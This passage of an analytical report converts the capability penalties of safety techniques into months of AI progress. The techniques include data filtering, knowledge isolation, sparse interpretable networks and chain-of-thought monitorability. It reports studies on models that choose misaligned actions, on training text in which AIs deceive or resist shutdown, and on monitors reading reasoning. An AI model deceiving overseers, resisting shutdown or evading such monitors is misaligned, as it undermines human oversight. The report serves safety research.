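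Scores on the index also shift because Epoch AI re-estimates every model as new benchmark results come in, keeping only Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Between the data Epoch AI used for its analysis in May and the data from September, GPT-5.5 Pro rose from 159.4 to 161.7 and Meta's Muse Spark fell from 155.1 to 152.6, although neither model had changed. Each revision is equivalent to about two months of progress. A developer that scores its model in May, before a safety change, and again in September, after the change, could measure a two-month penalty or gain that comes entirely from the revision.

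### If the frontier has sped up

In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The trend line was at 167.9 on the model's release date, so the score was about 6 points above trend, at the upper edge of the prediction interval. A single result this high could be due to chance, or the frontier could now be improving faster than 14 points a year. If it is, every conversion from points to months overstates the number of months.

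Some of the excess probably comes from revisions to the index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* lists GPT-6 Astra's score as 166, and by November Epoch AI had it at 169. If the same revision raised Fable 5.2's score by 3 points, half of that model's lead over the trend comes from comparing a November score with a line fitted to September data.

Other evidence also points to a faster pace. The highest score rose from 150.3 for GPT-5 Pro in October 2025 to 174 thirteen months later, or 22 points a year (19 without the suspected 3 points). In November METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR concluded capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3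 to 3 times.

That conclusion is hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The assessment also covers only one company, which may not be typical of the frontier. The table therefore includes a doubled pace as a possibility alongside the measured paces. Its last column assumes that doubling training compute adds 2.8 ECI points, the estimate derived from Meta's Llama models.

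| Pace, ECI points a year | Basis | One point, days | Ten points, months | Doubled compute requirement, months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Non-reasoning models, 2023–2025 | 61 | 20 | 5.6 |
| 14 | Reasoning models, 2024–2026 | 26 | 8.6 | 2.4 |
| 22 | Best score, October 2025 to November 2026 | 17 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| 28 | Twice the reasoning trend | 13 | 4.3 | 1.2 |

The shorter lag in the last column assumes that the 2.8 points stay the same when the frontier speeds up. That holds if the speed-up comes from developers adding compute or improving their methods faster. But if newer methods get more capability out of each doubling, a developer that gives up a doubling also loses more points. If this explains the whole speed-up, the larger loss cancels out the faster progress and the lag stays at 2.4 months.

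A faster pace has the opposite effect on penalties that developers already measure in time, making them equivalent to more points. Anthropic's six-week training delay equals 1.6 points at a pace of 14 points a year and 3.2 points at 28. A later speed-up doesn't change how far behind Kimi K3 was in July, because that gap depends only on frontier progress before then.

Fable 5.2 also shows that the progress a model loses can differ from how far it ends up behind the trend. Suppose a safety change had lowered its score by ten points, to 164. At the trend's pace, Anthropic would have lost 8.6 months of progress. However, the trend line passed 164 at the start of August, so the model would have been only 3.3 months behind the trend on release. The rest of the loss would have erased its lead over the trend.

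### Official evaluations and single benchmarks

DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model from April 2026, is the clearest case of one model getting different results on two test suites. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that evaluates AI models, put V4 about 8 months behind the frontier, at roughly the level of GPT-5. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about 2 months old.

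CAISI drew its trend from 16 benchmarks and 35 models, and tested V4 on nine benchmarks in five fields, giving each field equal weight. Its statistical model is a simpler version of Epoch AI's S-shaped curve, with the same slope for every task. On CAISI's capability scale, each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5, released a day earlier, scored 1,260, so V4's odds of solving a given task are about 12 times lower.

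If 460 points equal 8 months, the frontier gains nearly 60 points a month. The 95 percent margin on each of the two scores is 28 points, or about half a month, while the choice of benchmarks changes the estimated lag by six months. CAISI committed to its suite before seeing results, and the developers couldn't have trained on two of its benchmarks, so the longer lag is more credible as a measure of general capability.

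The ECI supports CAISI's estimate. V4 scored 149.2, and GPT-5, released 8.6 months earlier, was the first frontier model to score higher. Measured against Epoch AI's trend line, V4 was 9.3 months behind.

CAISI's individual benchmarks disagree almost as much as the two suites do:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro, percent | Claude Opus 4.6, percent | GPT-5.5, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics competition) | 96 | 95 | 96 |
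| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics competition) | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32 | 46 | 71 |

On mathematics, V4 was ahead of Opus 4.6, a model from February, and on PUMaC it was level with the newest American model. But all three models scored near the maximum on PUMaC, where the test no longer measures differences between them, so converting only that score would miss any lag. On PortBench, which DeepSeek couldn't have seen, V4 was 34 points behind GPT-5.5 and barely ahead of GPT-5.4 mini, a small, cheap model that scored 41 percent.

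The evidence for Kimi K3 is patchier. On GPQA Diamond, Moonshot AI's model card lists 93.5 percent for Kimi K3, 92.6 for Claude Fable 5, 93.5 for GPT-5.5 and 94.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Depending on the comparison model, Kimi K3 was ahead of the frontier, level with GPT-5.5 from April, or just behind GPT-5.6 Sol, released a week before it. In a single run of 198 questions, chance alone moves a score this high by about 1.8 points, which converts to about two and a half months. Moonshot also tested Fable 5 with a fallback that passes some requests to a weaker model, which may have lowered Fable 5's score.

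Even the ranking of models can change from one coding benchmark to another. Handy AI's *Model Drop* notes that in Moonshot's own results, Kimi K3 lost to both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on DeepSWE, beat Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench, and beat both on Program Bench. Moonshot AI's announcement, *Kimi K3*, concedes that the model still trails both in overall performance.

The gap in hacking ability was much larger. When Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested the model together for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, it scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks in which a model must turn a known flaw in a browser component into a working attack. It never reached the final stage, which is to run code of its choosing on the target. The best American models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

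UK AISI and CAISI don't convert these results into months, and their estimate of Kimi K3's general hacking ability has a wide interval because it comes from that one benchmark. Other sources give a rough idea of the gap in months. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in October the best open-weight model scored about as well on cybersecurity as the top closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. UK AISI had previously estimated the gap between open and closed models at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in early 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

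The testers ran the American models in the hacking tests with safeguards off to measure what they could do. Customers get versions that refuse many of these requests. The same American model can therefore be far ahead of Kimi K3 at hacking with its safeguards off but behind it with them on. A developer measuring its own penalty has to decide whether to test with safeguards on or off.

### Time horizons and their problems

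METR's time horizon is a second general measure, but it covers fewer models. METR warns that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models, and a measurement usually takes at least one to two weeks. In May 2026 the list still had no figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3.

The closest substitute for a time horizon measurement of Kimi K3 is a hacking test. UK AISI and CAISI ran the model through a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 succeeded in 1 of 10 attempts, while the two best American models succeeded in 6 and 7. That puts the American models above the 50 percent mark and Kimi K3 well below it, but one task isn't enough to estimate a horizon or a lag. If Kimi K3's horizon was also 5.1 months behind, and horizons double every 3.6 months, the frontier's horizon would have been about 2.7 times as long.

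An older pair of models has both time horizons and ECI scores. In its first study, METR estimated the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, at about 50 minutes. It gives about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, released that August. The difference is 1.45 doublings, which converts to 5.2 months at the current pace and 10 months at the seven-month doubling time that METR estimated in 2025. The ECI gap is 8.2 points, or 7.0 months. GPT-5 came out 5.4 months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

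METR finds a model's horizon by having it attempt over a hundred software tasks, six times each, and fitting a curve for its chance of success against the time a human needs. The horizon describes a trend across tasks, so the model doesn't necessarily have a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

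Some known flaws in time horizons matter little for converting a gap into months. METR thinks its human times are too long, because the people it hires know less about each task than someone who does such work every day. If the times are too long by the same proportion on every task, dividing one horizon by another cancels the error. METR also finds similar trends at 50 and 80 percent success, so the choice of threshold shouldn't change a lag much.

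The upper limit of the task set is a bigger problem. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks that long. By November Kinniment and colleagues had added harder tasks and measured horizons of up to 27 hours. Near the limit, the result can depend on a few tasks. If we can't distinguish a 16-hour horizon from a 32-hour one, the lag is uncertain by 3.6 months.

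Horizons also differ by field. METR found similar exponential growth outside software but at very different levels, and expects horizons across all valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. Models do worse on messy tasks, and they do worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic check scores it. The November update included tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. A safety change could badly hurt performance on this sort of work without shortening the measured horizon.

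### Ten percent on each scale

The table converts a "ten percent" penalty on each of these scales into months. It assumes that effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, ECI rises 14 points a year, and scores on CAISI's scale rise nearly 60 points a month, as its results imply.

| Ten percent less of what | Frontier progress |
|---|---|
| Odds of solving a task on CAISI's scale | about 10 days |
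| Effective compute | 14 days |
| Time horizon | 17 days |
| GPQA Diamond score, from 80 to 72 percent | 4.2 months |
| ECI score, from 174 to 156.6 | 15 months, but meaningless |

Effective compute and time horizons give similar answers because both grow 10- to 15-fold a year.

The ECI figure is meaningless because the scale has no natural zero. The earlier version of the scale, by Ho and colleagues, puts its zero somewhere else. Fable 5.2's ECI score of 174 is about 3.66 on that version, and ten percent of 3.66 equals 8.7 ECI points, or 7.5 months. Ten percent of the same model's score is therefore 15 months or 7.5, depending only on where the scale puts its zero.

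Lewis (2026) argues more generally, in *General capability*, that no measure of AI capability has equal steps. On a thermometer, each degree is the same amount of extra heat, but a ten-point gain on a benchmark or index may reflect a small improvement at one level and a huge one at another. If so, losing twice as many points doesn't mean a model lost twice as much capability.

Converting a gap into months avoids part of this problem. Finding when the frontier was last as good as Kimi K3 requires only the order of the models' scores and their release dates. Stretching or squeezing the scale changes the points but not the order or the dates, so the answer is still 4.4 months. Dividing the gap in points by a yearly pace does require equal steps on the scale, or at least a frontier that rises in a straight line on it. Matching by date is therefore safer whenever dated models with similar scores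 exist.

Matching doesn't help when two metrics rank the models differently, as the coding benchmarks do with Kimi K3 and Fable 5, because there is no single lag to find.

### Tied on the index, 17 points apart at work

The two leading models of November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, roughly tied on the ECI, so the index gives a lag of zero. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested both and four other models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. People graded the results against the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. None of the six models met it on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent.

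The 17 points are hard to convert into months. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported an average of 65 percent for the leaders at that time, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. If the two rounds are comparable, GPT-6.2 Astra only reached a level that other models had reached about two months earlier, and it did no better than its predecessor despite an ECI score about 5 points higher. The S-shaped score curve gives a longer lag of between 3.5 and nearly 10 months for a fall from 82 to 65 percent, using the slopes of real benchmarks, but nobody has estimated the slope for these tasks.

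The gap is also less certain than the index scores because the October round had only 11 tasks. If one model fully succeeds on two tasks that the other completely fails, that alone can create an 18-point difference.

Still, a model's scores on benchmarks and at work may differ for good reasons. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks mostly contain tasks whose answers are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models to do well on them. Epoch AI's own tasks include graphic design and planning research projects, which require a model to gather background information and use several tools.

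Other work-based tests rank the two models differently. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology, but finds it weak at software engineering. So Hong's result doesn't establish that Fable 5.2 is better at work in general. The model may be better only at the sort of work Epoch AI does.

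Models in the previous generation already had uneven capabilities. Lee split the ECI by subject and found that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 on software engineering, though it was 2 points behind GPT-6 Astra overall. If the frontier gains 14 points a year in each subject, GPT-6 Astra was 1.7 months ahead of Fable 5.1 overall and 2.6 months behind it in software engineering.

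### Choosing a metric for a decision

A penalty factor from controlled training runs is the most useful measure for a research team deciding whether to adopt a safer training recipe, since the team can convert it into months with whatever growth rate it trusts. An index score is too coarse for this, because Kimi K3's interval in months is about ten times as wide as the lag that a penalty factor of 1.1 produces.

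A broad index is better suited to a company that wants to know how a finished model will compare with its rivals, provided both versions of the model are scored in the same edition. The company should then match the scores to dated models and add tests that its training data can't have contained. Otherwise it may underestimate the lag, as with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was 2 months behind on chosen benchmarks but 8 months behind on CAISI's. A company that sells mainly to programmers or lawyers should give more weight to tests of that work than to the index.

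The time horizon is useful for assessing how much a model can do without supervision and whether a weaker model would slow down the company's own research. METR's tasks are mostly about software, so the company would also need tasks that test judgement, such as choosing which experiment to run next.

Security decisions require tests of the dangerous skill itself, and a lag in months may be the wrong unit. Kimi K3 was months behind the frontier and still completed a full simulated network attack once in ten attempts. An official deciding how to protect small companies will learn more from that one success than from the lag. Some safety changes are also meant to lower a score. If a developer removes hacking knowledge from a model, the months lost on a hacking benchmark measure how well the removal worked, and the penalty is whatever the model loses elsewhere.

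Average gaps between groups of developers can help show how large a penalty is. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models were 4 months behind the best closed ones on the ECI. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. Doubling the compute requirement is equivalent to a delay of about 3 months, which is a little smaller than the open-weight gap and less than half the average gap between Chinese and American models.

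Even these averages depend on the rule used to calculate them. The gap between open and closed models averaged 8 points, which converts to 6.9 months at 14 points a year. Epoch AI's rule, which counts an open model as matching any closed model that isn't significantly better, gives 4 months. Requiring the open model to score strictly higher gives 6 months. Epoch AI thinks both figures may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and the leading companies don't release all of their best models. The gaps also reflect differences in chips, data and staff, so they can't be used to estimate how far a safety choice would set back any one developer.

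## Filtered training data and sparse networks

A developer can make a model safer by filtering its training data or redesigning its network. These methods include some of the least and some of the most compute-intensive safety measures that researchers have estimated. Filtering dangerous biology out of the training text takes less than 1 percent of the training compute, equal to about a day of frontier progress. A network designed so that people can trace its inner workings needs roughly 100 to 1,000 times the compute of an ordinary one, or 20 to 31 months of progress by the standard formula.

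Both figures come from models far below the frontier. A lag of days is too short to confirm with any benchmark. The lag of about two years depends heavily on disputed growth rates and on a technique that is still very inefficient.

### Filtering out dangerous biology

Users of an open-weight model can train it further, and a few hundred steps usually restore knowledge that the developer tried to suppress after the original training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep the knowledge out from the start. Their filter works in two stages:

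1. A program searches each document for 6,178 technical terms, such as the names of viruses and laboratory methods. About 92 percent of documents contain too few of these terms to raise suspicion and go straight into the training set.
2. A small language model reads the remaining documents and rejects those that look dangerous.

The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document the word list flagged. This cut 8.4 percent of documents from the main training text and 9.4 percent from a smaller, higher-quality collection used at the end. The word list is crude. In one test, fewer than half of the documents it flagged were about the target topics.

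The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens of filtered or unfiltered text. They kept the amount of text equal by repeating some documents in the filtered data or adding harmless replacements. Filtering lowered scores on questions about dangerous biology from 36 percent to between 24 and 27 percent when the questions came without a list of possible answers. The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on dangerous biology material, though they could still use dangerous information that a user put in the prompt.

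The most thorough filter took 2.6 × 10^20 operations, including building the word list and training the small model. That is 0.83 percent of the 3.14 × 10^22 operations in a training run, or 1.1 days of progress at 15-fold yearly growth. The share should fall as models grow, because the filter's computation depends only on the amount of text. For a model ten times as large trained on the same text, the share would be below 0.1 percent.

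However, counting operations understates the chip time that filtering takes. The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, or 2,900 chip-hours, nearly a fifth of the 15,600 that a training run needed. The chips must have run far below full speed. Filtering needn't delay a model, since a developer can filter the text in advance and reuse it.

A filter could also reduce capability by removing useful text. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with four general benchmarks. The unfiltered model averaged 56.1 percent, and four filtered versions averaged between 55.5 and 57.9 percent. Three of them beat the unfiltered model, mostly because they scored higher on a test that involves guessing the last word of a passage. Removing virology text is unlikely to improve that skill, so the differences are probably chance variation between training runs.

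On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, all four filtered models scored lower, by 0.1 to 1.8 points. If MMLU has the same slope as GPQA Diamond, the largest drop equals about a month of progress. The benchmark results are therefore consistent with either no loss or a loss of several weeks.

### Filtering out text about misaligned AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar filter to a problem closer to scheming. Training text includes fiction and safety research in which AI systems deceive people or resist being shut down. A model trained on enough of these examples might learn to predict that AIs behave this way, and then do the same.

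The models again had 6.9 billion parameters, and the word list flagged 9.3 percent of the main training text. On questions that offered an aligned and a misaligned action, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned one 45 percent of the time and the filtered model 31 percent. Adding text worked better than removing it, and the rate fell to 9 percent when synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems made up about 1 percent of the training text.

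Across seven benchmarks, the average score was 49 percent without filtering and 48 percent with it. It was 45 percent when the synthetic documents appeared throughout training and 47 percent when they appeared only near the end. Tice and colleagues call this a minimal safety tax.

That is fair for filtering, but with the added documents, some scores fell by more than the average. With late insertion, MMLU fell from 53 to 47 percent, which would equal about three months at GPQA Diamond's slope. With insertion throughout, PIQA, a test of physical common sense, fell from 66 to 55 percent, and guessing would score 50.

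Some of this could be chance, because each training run took about 20,000 H100 hours, which was too much compute to repeat any of them. PIQA scores also vary a lot for other reasons. The unfiltered models in this study and in *Deep Ignorance* came from the same main training run, but one scored 66 and the other 76 after different later training and under different test settings. A developer could reasonably treat the loss from filtering as close to zero, but should measure the effect of the added documents again before assuming that it is also close to zero.

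### Isolating knowledge and then deleting it

A filter fails when it misses dangerous documents, and it removes useful ones along with them. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, kept all the text and tried to confine the unwanted knowledge to one part of the network. They used biology as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia:

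1. Reserve a small part of each layer for biology, in this case one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units.
2. When the model reads an article labelled as biology, update only the reserved part.
3. For a sample of articles on other subjects, switch the reserved part off, so that the rest of the network learns to work without it.
4. Train normally on everything else.
5. After training, set the reserved part to zero.

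The labels don't have to be perfect, because once the reserved part starts to specialise, biology that the labels missed mostly ends up there too. The deletion was also hard to reverse. Restoring the model's knowledge of biology took 350 steps of further training, compared with 50 for a common method that suppresses knowledge after training.

Shilov and colleagues measured the cost by the model's error in predicting text. A small rise in error can represent a lot of compute, so they trained four ordinary models of different sizes and fitted a curve:

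ℓ = α × C^(−β)

Here ℓ is the error, C is the training compute, and α and β are constants fitted to the four models. Solving for C gives the compute at which an ordinary model would have the same error. If β were 0.1, for example, a 0.5 percent rise in the error would be equivalent to losing 5 percent of the compute.

On general topics, the model with isolated biology did as well as an ordinary one trained with 5 percent less compute.

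P = 1 / 0.95 = 1.053

months = 12 × ln 1.053 / ln 15 = 0.23

That is seven days, or eight if we use the 6 percent penalty the paper gives elsewhere. The table converts the paper's results for three groups of subjects and compares isolation with two simple filters.

| Method | General topics | Medicine, chemistry, environment | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove biology articles | 10% gain, 0.4 months ahead | 7% penalty, 0.3 months | 95% penalty, 13 months |
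| Remove biology and related subjects | 15% gain, 0.6 months ahead | 67% penalty, 4.9 months | 96% penalty, 14 months |
| Isolate and delete biology | 5% penalty, 0.2 months | 38% penalty, 2.1 months | 99% penalty, 20 months |

The losses in biology are intended, but those in medicine and chemistry are side effects. A company that sells to hospitals would care more about being two months behind in those two fields than about being a week behind in general knowledge.

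Because the compute budget is fixed, filtering out biology leaves more training for other subjects, which seems to improve general knowledge. But biology made up only 3.7 percent of the text, so the extra training is unlikely to explain a 10 percent gain. Dropping a subject may free up capacity in a small network. The fitted curve may also be off by several percentage points, in which case the 5 percent penalty for isolation is just as uncertain.

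Isolation still uses nearly 4 percent of the training on biology articles, from which the rest of the network learns almost nothing. This could account for most of the 5 percent penalty. If so, the penalty would be smaller for rarer material, and Shilov and colleagues think truly dangerous text is probably rarer than biology is on Wikipedia.

They also suggest keeping the undeleted model for trusted users, such as medical researchers, so that one training run yields two models. With the strictest settings, the undeleted model learned biology only as well as an ordinary model trained with 85 percent less compute, a lag of 8.4 months. Looser settings greatly reduced that penalty and still allowed strong deletion afterwards.

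### Why a one-week lag is hard to confirm

A penalty factor of 1.053 would lower a model's ECI score by about 0.2 points, which is less than a twentieth of the width of Kimi K3's 90 percent interval. The one-week estimate comes entirely from a controlled comparison of small models.

The small size of those models creates more doubt than the disputed growth rates. By the usual formula, the 254-million-parameter run took about 8 × 10^18 operations, while the largest frontier runs have probably passed 10^26, which is seven factors of ten more. If the penalty factor grew by 5 percent with each factor of ten, it would be 1.48 at the frontier, and the lag would be 1.7 months instead of a week. Shilov and colleagues measured the penalty at only one size, so their experiment can't rule this out. They did find that isolation works better as models grow from 8 to 64 million parameters, but that is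 little evidence about the penalty.

The penalty could equally well shrink as networks grow, because a large network can probably spare one attention head per layer more easily than a small one.

### An early design for readable networks

Filtering controls what a model knows but doesn't show what the model is doing. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes its role hard to interpret. Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic tried to reduce this problem in *Softmax Linear Units* (2022) with a change called SoLU, which makes strongly active neurons suppress weakly active ones. For example, activations of 4, 1, 4 and 1 become roughly 2, 0, 2 and 0.

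"Softmax Linear Units" reports that a model with SoLU alone performed like an ordinary model 30 to 50 percent smaller, and that the penalty was greater for larger models. Converting this into months requires an assumption about training text. If the amount of text stays the same, compute is proportional to model size, so the penalty factor is 1.4 to 2 and the lag is 1.6 to 3.1 months at today's pace. Developers usually increase the text in proportion to model size, so compute grows with the square of the size. The factor is then 2 to 4 and the lag is 3.2 to 6.1 months.

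An extra normalisation step, which rescales the activations, removed nearly all of this penalty. Models of up to about 50 billion parameters then performed like ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size. In most of the models, human raters could find a plausible meaning for about 60 percent of neurons, up from 35 percent.

But Elhage and colleagues suspected that the extra step let the network represent some unrelated features in weak activations, which the raters didn't examine. They later became more pessimistic about their measure of interpretability for the same reason. The interpretability gain also shrank in the largest model, where raters understood 42 percent of neurons, compared with 33 percent in the ordinary version. Part of the reduction in the capability penalty may therefore have come from giving up some interpretability, which is a reason to measure both whenever a safety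 technique's penalty falls.

### Networks with almost no connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI made a much more drastic change in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. An ordinary Transformer uses nearly all of its weights, which are the strengths of its connections. In a weight-sparse Transformer, most weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections for a researcher to follow.

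Training starts with an ordinary network. After each step, the procedure keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the others to zero. It keeps fewer and fewer over the first half of training, until about 1 weight in 1,000 remains in the sparsest models. A typical network in these experiments has eight layers and about 400 million weights by the usual count, so the sparsest version would use about 400,000.

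Gao and colleagues trained all the models on Python code. To test whether people could understand the models, they wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a piece of text with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its ability to do the task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same prediction error.

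The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another detects whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the text. The researchers also understood a bracket-counting circuit well enough to predict what kind of input would make it fail. This circuit averages over all the text so far, so a long list weakens the signal and causes mistakes. Long lists also caused mistakes in similarly capable ordinary models.

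Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of comparable capability, both for training and for use. At 15-fold yearly growth:

months = 12 × ln 100 / ln 15 = 20.4

months = 12 × ln 1000 / ln 15 = 30.6

On these numbers, a developer that trained a sparse network with a frontier budget in December 2026 would get a model as good as the best ones from between May 2024 and spring 2025, roughly the period from GPT-4o to o3. The developer couldn't make up the difference by spending more. If an ordinary frontier run cost $2.5 billion, a sparse run of equal capability would cost $250 billion to $2.5 trillion, while OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on all its compute in 2026.

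These lags cover only the training penalty. Because of the inference penalty, customers would pay roughly frontier prices for a model about two years out of date.

### Why the long lag is a weak estimate

The choice of growth rate barely changes a small lag, but it changes a large one by years:

| Assumed pace | Factor 1.053, days | Factor 100, months | Factor 1,000, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute grows 7.9-fold a year | 9 | 27 | 40 |
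| 15-fold | 7 | 20 | 31 |
| 30-fold | 6 | 16 | 24 |
| 300-fold | 3 | 10 | 15 |
| ECI rises 14 points a year, 2.8 points per doubling of compute | 5 | 16 | 24 |

The first four rows combine 5-fold annual growth in training compute with annual algorithmic progress of 1.57-fold, 3-fold, 6-fold and 60-fold. The 60-fold rate is probably too high for the frontier. Even without it, a factor between 100 and 1,000 could still equal 16 to 40 months of progress.

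All of these conversions also assume steady growth over the whole lag. That is safe for a lag of a week but not two or three years, because frontier progress sped up in 2024.

The ECI row also extrapolates well beyond its data. The 2.8 points come from Meta's Llama models, and even the widest family, Llama 3.1, covers only about a 50-fold range of training compute, while the row applies the slope to a factor of 1,000.

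This technique may not have a single penalty factor, because nobody has shown that sparse and ordinary networks improve at the same rate as compute grows. If each tenfold increase in compute multiplied or divided the factor by 1.5, six tenfold increases would make it about 11 times larger or smaller, which would lengthen or shorten the lag by almost 11 months.

The developer also chooses how sparse to make the network. Removing more weights makes it easier to understand but less capable, so each level of sparsity has its own capability penalty. Gao and colleagues found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability, and they don't expect sparse networks ever to reach frontier capability. A developer could therefore use the full thousand times the compute and still end up with a frontier model that nobody can interpret.

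### How the cost might fall

Much of the penalty comes from hardware. An AI chip reaches full speed when it multiplies large, regular blocks of numbers. A sparse network's few nonzero weights are scattered irregularly, so the chip spends most of its time multiplying by zero. An H100 has other circuits that can skip the zeros, but they are about 16 times slower. Gao and colleagues found that these circuits finish the computation sooner once fewer than 1 percent of the weights are nonzero.

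That helps less with training than with use. Each layer needs three large multiplications per training step, which take roughly equal compute. Two involve the sparse weights and can skip zeros. The third stays dense because it calculates how every weight should change, including those currently at zero. Even if the first two took no time, training would be only three times as fast, which would shorten the lag by 4.9 months. A larger speedup would require estimating which weights will matter without calculating every change. Gao and colleagues think this is possible, perhaps by spreading the calculation over many steps.

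They also list ways to get more capability from the same computation. Many neurons in their models go dead during training and contribute nothing, and better ways of restarting them would reduce this waste. The training procedure probably doesn't search efficiently for the best connections to keep. Slowly thinning a full network would take a great deal of computation at large scale, but early tests with much faster thinning gave similar results. Another idea is to combine sparse weights with a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some parts of the network work on each token.

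Gao and colleagues didn't pursue most of the hardware improvements, because these would have slowed their research. Their range is therefore closer to the penalty for a first prototype than to the lowest achievable penalty.

The penalty for isolating knowledge fell sharply in this way. Shilov and colleagues tested an earlier version of their technique on the same biology task, and the fully trained model performed about as well as a simple filtered model a fifth of the way through training. That suggests a penalty factor of about 5, or 7 months, compared with a week for the improved version. The penalty for sparse networks may not fall similarly, because part of it is physical. Moving scattered weights individually takes extra wiring on a chip, so Gao and colleagues conclude that even specialised hardware couldn't make sparse networks as efficient as ordinary ones.

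Later work adds to the evidence that sparsity makes networks easier to understand. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models. The networks it examines include a coding model from Gao and colleagues. These findings from small models strengthen the case for studying sparse networks, but they don't reduce the compute needed to train large ones.

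Developers may be able to get some of the benefit without building a sparse frontier model. Gao and colleagues want to train sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and look for patterns that also appear in ordinary networks. Even this is ambitious, because GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train, and a sparse equivalent built with 2020 methods would need 3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26, as much as some of the largest recent training runs. Better methods since then should lower that considerably, provided they also work for sparse networks.

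Their other proposal is to train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with connecting layers that translate between the two. The sparse model would cover only a narrow subject, such as deception. In early tests on small models, the team changed one readable feature in the sparse network and used the translation to shift the ordinary network's output in the expected direction, strongly in one case and less so in another. The ordinary model keeps its full capability, so the only lag comes from compute diverted from training to the extra research. If the research took 1 percent of that compute, the lag would be 1.3 days.

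## A smaller model that reasons longer in readable text

Researchers can trace the inner workings of a sparse network, but this approach takes an enormous amount of computation. They can use less by reading the reasoning a model wrote before it answered. This works best when a fairly small model writes a lot, but such a model usually needs more computation per answer than a large model that writes little. OpenAI calls this extra computation the monitorability tax.

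If the tax doubles the computation per answer, falling prices cancel the added cost in roughly three and a half to seven and a half months. Users also wait longer for each answer, and falling prices do much less to shorten that wait.

### Reasoning models and reasoning effort

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. Developers train it by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers and so favours whatever steps lead to them. Many of these models have a reasoning effort setting that controls how much they write. A model might write a few lines before answering a mathematics question at low effort, and many pages at high effort.

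A language model writes one token at a time and can do only a limited amount of calculation before each one. If a problem needs more steps than that, the model has to do the rest in text that people can read. A larger model usually has more layers, so it can do more of the work internally. At equal capability, a smaller model should therefore write out more of its reasoning, unless it is too weak to make good use of written steps.

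OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) used 13 evaluations to test how well a monitor could predict facts about a model's behaviour, such as whether it had relied on a hint. Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. In almost every test, reading the chain of thought worked much better than looking only at actions and answers.

### Comparing models at equal capability

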